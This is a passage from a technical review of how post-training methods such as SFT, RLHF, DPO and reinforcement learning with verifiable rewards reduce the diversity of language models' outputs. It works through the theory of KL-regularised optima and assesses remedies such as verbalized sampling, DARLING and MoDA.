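Diversity roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks and came close to the base model's level on Reddit posts. Average diversity on the other 12 tasks stayed at 0.118. The conclusion therefore holds for most of the tasks but not for summarisation.

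Without reasoning, the models recovered variety but wrote worse summaries. The share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts, from 98% to 50% on CNN/Daily Mail articles and from 96% to 74% on XSum. Accuracy on several mathematics and programming tasks also dropped sharply. These models had never learned to answer with an empty reasoning section, and some of the added differences between summaries are probably mistakes.

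The summarization results suggest that format partly explains why Think lost more diversity than Instruct at SFT, although Karouzos and colleagues use this test to rule format out. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the Think model after SFT had a diversity of 0.083 with reasoning and 0.249 without it, compared with 0.223 for the Instruct model at the same stage. The gap between the two lines therefore disappeared when both had to answer directly, as it also did on Reddit summaries. Summaries account for about a third of the average difference between the lines at SFT, so format may explain a substantial part of what the study attributes to data.

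### The loss grows with model size

Most of these stage-by-stage results come from models of about 7 billion parameters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) examined how the loss of diversity changes with model size by comparing official base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion.

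Every model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". A language model then labeled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the cultural setting. The diversity score was the entropy of the labels, averaged over the attributes. A model that set every story in a forest would score zero for location, even if the wording varied.

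In both families, larger base models generated more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generated less varied stories than smaller tuned ones, so the gap between base and tuned versions grew with model size. *NoveltyBench* had already found that larger tuned models gave fewer distinct answers. The comparison with base models shows that this weakness did not come from pretraining.

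Springer and colleagues also tried prompts meant to increase variety. One asked the tuned model to list ideas before writing, and another asked it to write several different stories in one reply. The second method raised diversity most, and with it the diversity of the Llama models stayed about the same as model size increased. With either method, the tuned models were still less diverse than the base models.

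Their proposed explanation is that larger models fit the tuning data more closely, which makes their output less varied if that data covers a narrow range of subjects. In their SFT runs, the models that assigned the highest probability to held-out tuning data generated the least varied stories. Training on more examples reduced diversity further, contrary to what one would expect if narrowness came from too little data.

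By contrast, fine-tuning on real survey answers brought the variety of models' answers close to that of people's. Survey data contains people's disagreements in roughly the right proportions, whereas instruction data usually has one good answer per prompt.

The official tuned models had also been through preference tuning, so their trend with size can't be attributed to SFT alone. Their developers may also have used different recipes for different sizes. The separate SFT runs didn't include preference tuning, but the link between fit and narrowness in those runs is a correlation across many training settings.

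The rise in base models' diversity with size may also be specific to stories, since West and Potts found that the larger Llama 3.1 base model chose random integers less evenly than the smaller one. A larger base model may produce a wider range of story settings and still choose one number more often.

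## What the training objective implies in theory

The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution, so mathematical analysis can isolate the objective's effects from those of the data, the model and the training algorithm. Experiments on separate training stages can't fully do this. If the exact solution has little variety, better training alone won't prevent collapse.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

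For one prompt x, a model's average reward after the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The distribution that maximises J is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. After substituting this into J, the reference model cancels out, leaving

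J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. RLHF therefore trains the model to match a particular target distribution. DPO has the same target, because its loss comes from the same formula.

For two answers A and B, Z cancels out as well:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β).

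At the optimum, the odds between two answers depend only on their odds under the reference model and on the difference between their rewards divided by β.

### How small differences in reward grow

The reward model's loss ties the gap between two rewards to the share of raters who prefer one answer. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

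If the reference model makes A and B equally likely, the odds of A over B at the optimum are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. The table gives A's share of their combined probability.

| β | A's share if 60% of raters prefer it | A's share if 51% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 59.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 69.0% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | 98.2% |

Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their summarisation experiment. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so we can't tell whether their optimum was this lopsided without also knowing the scale of their rewards.

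GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They also trained a small simulated model, which settled on the single highest-reward answer when β was low. With a higher β, the model spread its choices more widely over the good answers but also gave more probability to bad ones.

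Whether a model is wrong to give A 98.3% of the time depends on why the raters disagreed. If 40% of people really prefer B, a model that almost always gives A serves them badly. If A is slightly better and the 40% who chose B were careless, the model should choose A. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so the objective leads to the same result.

The gap may also be wider than the raters' disagreement warrants. If only one person judges each pair, the data show a winner and a loser rather than a 60% preference. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so only early stopping or the need to fit similar pairs limits the gap.

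### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, a model trained to the optimum without a KL penalty would always give that answer. With the usual KL penalty, the optimum matches the raters' proportions only if the penalty's weight β is 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real model does. The mismatch remains even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

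Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which some people's preferences have almost no effect on the tuned model. Their main argument attributes this to a lopsided reference model rather than a small β. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%. At a β of 1, tuning raises A's probability to only 1.5%, even though most raters prefer it.

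Lowering β gives the raters more influence, but the balance then tips quickly. A and B are equally likely when

β = [r(A) − r(B)] / [log π_ref(B) − log π_ref(A)],

a condition that GX-Chen and colleagues derive and confirm in a simulation. In this example the balance point is about 0.088, and at 0.05 A already has 97%. A's share lies between 10% and 90% only if β is between about 0.06 and 0.17. A prompt with many good answers has a different balance point for each pair, so no single β can make them all equally likely.

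Xiao and colleagues looked for preference collapse in practice by drawing two answers per prompt from reference models based on Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. These models usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

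If so, this is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear. Suppose each extra token has a typical probability of 1/1.2. An answer with 50 more tokens would then be about 9,000 times less likely, but there would also be about 9,000 times as many ways to write one like it. The formula for the optimum also applies to whole opinions, provided that every text expressing an opinion gets the same reward. The relevant reference probability is then the total for all those texts, and two opinions can have similar totals even if two sampled texts have very different probabilities.

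### Answers with equal rewards

In RLVR, every correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The reward gap between two correct answers is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B).

Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer 30% of the time, a rare correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer 69% of the time. At a β of about 0.19, the optimal policy is correct 99% of the time. The common answer then has 95.8% of the probability and the rare one 3.2%, still a ratio of 30 to 1. Lowering β further would remove more errors without changing the ratio.

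GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse often results from solving the training problem correctly. But they count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, which is a stricter standard than keeping the base model's variety. In the example, the rare answer becomes three times as common, and its chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples rises from 15% to about 40%.

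Equal rewards therefore explain why reinforcement learning doesn't correct an existing imbalance. They don't explain a loss of quality-filtered diversity, because the correct answers are exactly as varied at the optimum as in the reference model. Every correct answer becomes more likely at the exact optimum, so pass@k should even rise.

### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Textbooks often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, which suggests that switching to forward KL would be an easy remedy for collapse.

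The textbook description comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places it on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A flexible model can fit both peaks under either divergence. In RLHF, moreover, the model isn't fitting π_ref. The penalty is only one part of the objective, and changing it changes the optimum. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

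π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With forward KL, the reference probability is still a factor in each answer's probability, so two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, and this cause of concentration is unchanged. Forward KL still amplifies differences in reward, though less sharply than reverse KL does. When 60% of raters prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equal probability, A's probability rises to 89% at a β of 0.1 and 98.8% at 0.01.

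Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for f-divergences, a broad family of penalties that includes forward and reverse KL. In every case, the reference model's imbalance carries over to the optimum.

### A preference for typical text

If raters also prefer familiar text, the imbalance grows even among equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research, which finds that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

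r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) The optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the power is 6. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. Without the bias, they would keep their original probabilities.

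The power applies to each text separately, so it favours stock phrases as well as common ideas. Suppose the reference model expresses one idea half the time, in ten equally likely wordings, and another idea 30% of the time, always in the same words. At a power of 6, the second idea would be more than 4,000 times as likely as the first.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a large base model, then used these values in a logistic model to predict which answer in each pair was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer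 one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

This supports a link between typical text and high ratings, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more helpful and more predictable. Length could also contribute, because models tend to become more certain as an answer goes on, and raters may find longer answers more helpful. The logistic model had no term for length.

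A bigger problem is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of N tokens, a per-token bias gives a power of 1 + α/(βN). With an α of 0.57, a β of 0.1 and 200 tokens, the power is 1.03, not 6.7. The power is larger for short answers such as jokes, and would reach 3.9 for 200 tokens if β were 0.001. The estimate therefore shows that the bias probably exists, but not that it is strong enough to cause collapse.

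Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs. These tests didn't control for correctness, and the judgements in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people. The rate was lowest for the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, at 52% to 56%. Kirk and colleagues trained on the same kind of summary comparisons and found a large loss of per-prompt diversity after RLHF, so typicality bias may not be the main reason for that loss.

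### Why a non-zero probability is little comfort

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof it offers is that an exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. When 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.01, B's probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so B would appear about once in 400 million billion answers. Language models give every token a non-zero probability however they are trained, so even text-davinci-002 had not collapsed by this standard.

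The same paper includes a more useful identity:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = entropy of π + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

The KL penalty rewards the model both for spreading its probability widely and for giving answers that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model's distribution is narrow, the second effect can outweigh the first.

### Small penalties and limited models

The optimum is the best of all possible distributions, including many that no real model can represent. Dymetman examines the case of a model that can represent fewer distributions, using rewards of 1 and 0.

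Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among all the correct answers. With a small penalty, only one model is optimal. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, that model approaches the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. It keeps all the base model's variety among correct answers.

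A model may be unable to match the filtered model, and must then choose between being correct and being varied. If μ is the share of a model's answers that are correct, the difference in the objective between models 1 and 2 is

J₁ − J₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) − β [KL(π₁‖π_ref) − KL(π₂‖π_ref)].

When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, the filtered model gives the three correct answers 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three in those proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. The second candidate scores higher for any β below about 0.06.

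Dymetman also trained a simple model to generate three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last.

| β | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
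|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model has about seven effective sequences. Dymetman points out that the simple model could have come much closer to the filtered model, and attributes the collapse to the training objective. But the closest version by one measure was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model, so a developer who wanted correct answers would have had good reason to reject that version.

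The model could still produce three sequences, all correct, by picking its first token at random and copying it twice, so its limits can't explain the final drop from three sequences to one. This version is closer to the base model than one that only writes 000, so it scores higher at every β above zero. The training algorithm failed to find it, probably because the advantage is tiny when β is small.

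### Larger updates for common answers

In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the standard objective ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, and a few evidently settled on 2. Since the rewards were equal, the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum.

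Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training updates a model. They analyse a model that chooses directly among a few outcomes, with a separate logit for each, and improves its average reward by gradient ascent. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

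d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Training scales the update to each outcome by that outcome's current probability. If two answers are equally good, the more common one therefore gains probability faster, so its lead grows. Random variation early in training can also decide which answer becomes more common, and this may be how some runs settled on 2.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the common correct answer starts at 30%, the rare one at 1% and the wrong answer at 69%. Following this equation until the model is correct 99% of the time reduces the rare answer to about 0.2%, while the KL-regularised optimum with the same accuracy would give it 3.2%.

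The result seems to depend on both the optimisation algorithm and KL regularisation, although Sinha and colleagues claim that it holds regardless of either. The multipliers come from ordinary gradient ascent on the logits. An alternative, the natural gradient, removes them, so equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards π*, and the same paper later describes it as opposing collapse, though a weak penalty may act too slowly to prevent collapse.

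They also tested GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, on a small grid with four equally rewarding regions. Even with an entropy bonus, the trained model put most of its probability on one region, which supports the mechanism in a simple setting. A language model shares its weights across all its answers, so an update that raises the probability of one answer can also raise the probability of similar ones.

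### What the theory leaves out

None of these results explains why SFT reduces a model's output diversity. SFT has no reward, and its optimum is the distribution of the training examples. The RLHF formula uses the SFT model as its reference, so any diversity already lost stays lost in the reference. In the Olmo 3 models, SFT accounted for nearly all the loss of diversity on open-ended prompts, so the theory of the KL-regularised optimum explains little of that loss. The theory also doesn't apply to the last stage of Olmo 3, because reinforcement learning there had no KL penalty.

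The theory also treats each prompt separately. It can explain why answers to the same prompt become alike, and Kirk and colleagues found the larger drop in diversity there. Answers to different prompts converge only if the reward favours the same content across prompts, as it apparently did in the model whose stories all ended at a wedding party.

Real training may also stop far from the optimum, which could help explain why a stronger KL penalty lowered per-prompt diversity in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Diversity at the optimum can fall as β rises over part of the range, for example when a weaker penalty lets the reward offset an imbalance in the reference model. But diversity fell across the whole range they tested, which suggests that the training process also contributed.

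In another case, training changed diversity much less than a near-deterministic optimum would imply. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on WildChat prompts with a reward model and two standard algorithms. Semantic diversity fell only from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of functionally different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, both changes within the margin of error. Lexical diversity rose. The training may have been too short to get near the optimum, or the starting model may already have lost most of its variety in earlier post-training.

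## Attempts to restore diversity and what they show about its cause

Attempts to restore diversity also test explanations for its loss. If a different prompt restores it, the tuned model could still produce varied outputs but didn't by default. If a different training objective preserves diversity without making answers worse, then making a model helpful doesn't require the loss. Both arguments depend on how researchers measure diversity, and the second also depends on a good measure of quality, which several of these studies lack.

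### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the strength of typicality bias, also proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee instead of one, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. To get 30 jokes, the user makes the request six times. Another version asks for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that threshold made Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers more varied.

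The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to whatever prompt it receives. For a request for one joke, that is a stock joke, but for a request for several jokes with probabilities, it is a range of jokes, which may resemble the range the model learned in pretraining. In one check, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12). When the prompt asked for a single state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. Similarly, GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split accurately but answered A every time.

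In the main tests, on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did, measured by embedding distance. In one published example, the model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". All three ordinary samples began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the three stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

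People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with 30 raters for each kind of writing.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, whether or not the prompt also asked for probabilities. The probabilities seem to have mattered more for poems and stories. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that, without any probabilities, asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. At least part of the benefit of verbalized sampling therefore probably comes from the list.

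Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge quality. Plain lists and standard verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Variants that added written reasoning or several turns of conversation improved quality in the larger models. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as the smaller ones. The 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores that the paper claims matches the rise in rated diversity for poems, so it isn't evidence that people thought the poems were better.

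Mathematics provides better evidence of useful variety. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. This experiment tested whether the extra variety helped another model learn, while a measure of diversity can reward differences that nobody needs.

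### How much variety a prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling on the checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. On the poem task, the base model had a semantic diversity of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% at every stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling therefore retained about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts.

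This suggests that DPO mostly changed the model's default behavior without removing its ability to write different poems. A third of the loss remained even with the better prompt. Springer and colleagues likewise found that tuned models remained less varied than base models when asked for several different stories. The remaining third may overstate what tuning destroyed, because some of the base model's measured diversity probably comes from off-task text.

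The recovery may also be smaller than it looks, because the diversity score covers 30 poems from six requests. If every request returned the same five poems, 360 of the 435 pairs would still be different, and the score would be 83% of what 30 equally dissimilar poems would get. A model could therefore score well by repeating a fixed list. This is a realistic possibility, since GPT-4o's lists of random answers had almost the same order every time.

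A model writing a list also has its earlier answers in context, so it can avoid repeating them. This doesn't help separate users who each ask for one joke. A chatbot could write five answers privately and show each user one at random, but that takes about five times as much computation, and users would still get the same few answers if the list hardly changed between requests.

Even with these limits, the results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues drew from studying the Olmo 3 models, that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their main test of this was to make the reasoning models answer without reasoning, which removes a possible cause of narrowness without prompting them for alternatives. They report only small increases in diversity, on stories and precise instructions. This supports only the narrower claim that switching off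 reasoning is not a general remedy.

Karouzos and colleagues compared independent answers from 7-billion-parameter models, whereas Zhang and colleagues had a much larger model write several answers together. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model might gain little from verbalized sampling. Testing it on the same checkpoints and tasks would show whether the studies disagree because of the models or the kind of prompt.

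Some remedies applied at inference are poor evidence that the tuned model kept its variety. Conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn and colleagues proposed, mixes in the base model while the tuned model generates text, so the added variety could come entirely from the base model. The method is still a reasonable tool for developers who have both models.

Another method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string and use it as a source of randomness. In a *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) test, Qwen3 8B named about 18 different shades of blue in 100 answers with ordinary prompts and 16 with this method. A source of randomness evidently doesn't help much if the model still maps different strings to the same few answers.

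### Steering a tuned model towards another view

A model's narrow default matters less if users can get other answers by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning also damages a model's ability to give those answers on request. They used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to prefer one end and tested them on questions not used in training.

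Researchers ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with 12 runs per model, one for each end of six dimensions. They also ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed instructions to favour each end. For example, the model had to choose the collectivist answer when told to prioritise the group and the individualist answer when told to prioritise personal choice.

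During SFT, the models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. They also became less able to take the other side when told to, and the final Llama 3.1 models could almost never do so. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker. The models lost this ability later in free-form answers, and some that no longer picked the opposing option from a pair could still argue for it in their own words.

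The models also became worse at recognising which answer expressed the opposing view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama 3.1 models only on matching answers to views. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults.

Such a fast recovery suggests the earlier training had made the ability hard to use rather than erased it. But the recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, so part of the recovery may come from relearning how to handle that kind of prompt. The original training was also extreme because every example pointed the same way, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. The results therefore show what one-sided tuning can do, but they don't measure how much steerability current chatbots have lost.

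The experiment still helps in interpreting attempts to restore diversity through prompting. A model whose default outputs are narrow may still be fully steerable, or it may have lost that flexibility too. A prompt's failure to restore variety doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a little further training may bring it back.

### Keeping the range of subjects during SFT

Springer and colleagues, who found that larger tuned models wrote less varied stories, tested their explanation by changing how SFT works. They argue that a model learns two things from example answers: what to write about and how to write it. Developers usually want only the second. If z is a short description of an answer's content, their target is

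p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the possible descriptions. R is the range of subjects the model learned in pretraining, and Q is the way of answering that it learns in SFT. In ordinary SFT, the examples determine both.

To separate them, Springer and colleagues put a description before each pretraining document, listing details such as its topic, main action and people. During SFT, the model receives a prompt, a description and an answer, but training computes the loss only on the answer, so the model gets no direct training on which subjects to choose. When it later answers a prompt, it first writes its own description and then an answer that matches it.

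On stories, Springer and colleagues' method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, in a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The method also gave more diverse answers on three sets of open-ended prompts, including *NoveltyBench*. More training examples made the answers more varied with this method but less varied with ordinary SFT. The researchers also report a better trade-off between diversity and quality.

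This is strong evidence that much of the loss in SFT comes from models copying the range of subjects in the examples, and that a model can learn to follow instructions without copying that range. It fits the survey experiments, in which SFT on varied answers produced varied models. The method requires adding descriptions to the pretraining data, so it can't repair a finished model. The results also don't show whether the recovered range would survive later preference tuning.

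### Changing the weights and rewards in preference tuning

The KL penalty rewards both entropy and closeness to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues (2025) separate these in Soft Preference Learning, which *Forty Shades of Blue* summarises as decoupling entropy from the KL penalty. With a weight h on entropy and β on closeness to the reference, the objective for one prompt is

Σ π(y) r(y) + h · entropy of π + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

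and its optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/h) · exp(r(y)/h).

If h equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. If h is twice β, three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up with probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The objective can therefore reduce an imbalance that ordinary RLHF would leave in place.

In the formula, a larger h also weakens the effect of real differences in quality. If the rewards contain a typicality bias of 0.5 and β is 0.1, restoring the reference model's original proportions would take an h of 0.6, and quality differences would then affect the log odds only a sixth as much as before. A larger h also raises the probability of unlikely nonsense, unless the reward model gives it a low enough score.

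GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead, in a method known as MARA. They rescale them so that the optimum gives substantial probability to every kind of high-reward answer. For two good answers to be equally likely at the optimum, the formula requires the rarer one to earn an extra

β · log[π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare)].

In the earlier example, β was 0.19, and the reference model gave a common correct answer 30% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. The rare answer would need a reward of about 1.65 instead of 1 to become as likely as the common one.

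GX-Chen and colleagues report that rescaling kept quality high and increased diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. A method like this depends on the reward scoring unusual answers correctly. In the same example, an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would need a bonus of 2.4, so a mistaken high score could do a lot of harm.

Dierking and colleagues suggest setting the mixture of views directly. A developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that target. If p(s) is the share of view s after ordinary RLHF and q(s) is its target share, the new optimum is proportional to

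p(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a,

where a runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If RLHF would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, the result is 91/9 at an a of 0.5 and 61/39 at 0.9. The relative probabilities of answers within each view don't change, so a model could express both views in the right proportions and still have one stock answer for each.

A preliminary test on a Llama 3 8B model rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mixture for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. The reward measured only which view an answer expressed, so the test doesn't show that the answers stayed as good in other respects.

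### Rewarding good answers for being different

DivPO is a form of DPO that draws its preference pairs from several answers to the same prompt, with an uncommon good answer as the preferred one and a common, weaker answer as the rejected one. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, also use DPO to add variety. They take answers from both the base and tuned models, have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers, and filter the results for safety and quality. DPO therefore need not push a model towards its stock answers if the preference pairs favour other answers.

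Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, provide a fairly clean comparison. Their method, DARLING, draws eight answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to decide which ones are equivalent. It then multiplies the quality reward of each answer by the share of the other answers that differ from it:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that are different.

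Suppose two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality reward, while the remaining jokes keep all of theirs. A bad joke gets little reward even if it is unusual.

Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the comparison in the second row below, they used the same quality reward model but no diversity reward. GPT-4o judged quality on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with a correction for length.

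| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers on *NoveltyBench* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Reinforcement learning for quality alone removed more than half of the remaining variety. With DARLING, which also rewards diversity, the model kept its variety and scored higher on quality. In the 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the number of different answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while training on quality alone lowered it to 2.31. DARLING again had the highest win rate.

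DARLING's results are good evidence that optimising a reward for quality doesn't have to make a model's outputs less diverse. They don't show that DARLING can restore all the diversity lost since pretraining, because the starting models had already been through SFT and preference tuning. The quality judgements also came from language models that read one answer at a time.

The result on mathematics is more convincing because a program checked the answers. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems and compared DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning on four competition benchmarks. DARLING improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k. The diversity reward seems to have helped the models explore different solutions during training, which would explain why single-attempt accuracy also rose.

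### Methods scored on what they optimise

*NoveltyBench* is not a fully independent test of DARLING. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels that the benchmark's classifier uses, and DARLING's training prompts come from WildChat, as do most of the benchmark's prompts. A model that learned to exploit a weakness in the training classifier might also score well on the benchmark, because the benchmark's classifier could share that weakness.

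One of the examples printed by Li and colleagues shows how this could happen. The user asks for the first website to check for a leather wallet, and wants a single suggestion without the whole thought process. Llama 3.3 70B answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, the shops are more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but each answer includes a long list of reasons, which the user had asked not to hear. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

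*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a method that adds a numbered role such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and trains the model to give a different answer in each of six roles. Every answer receives a reward for quality. An answer whose quality is above a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt also receives a reward for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. Penalties discourage excess length, switching language and mentioning the role. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives an ordinary answer.

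The next table shows how MoDA changed *NoveltyBench* results for four models. Quality is the benchmark's own score.

| Model | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
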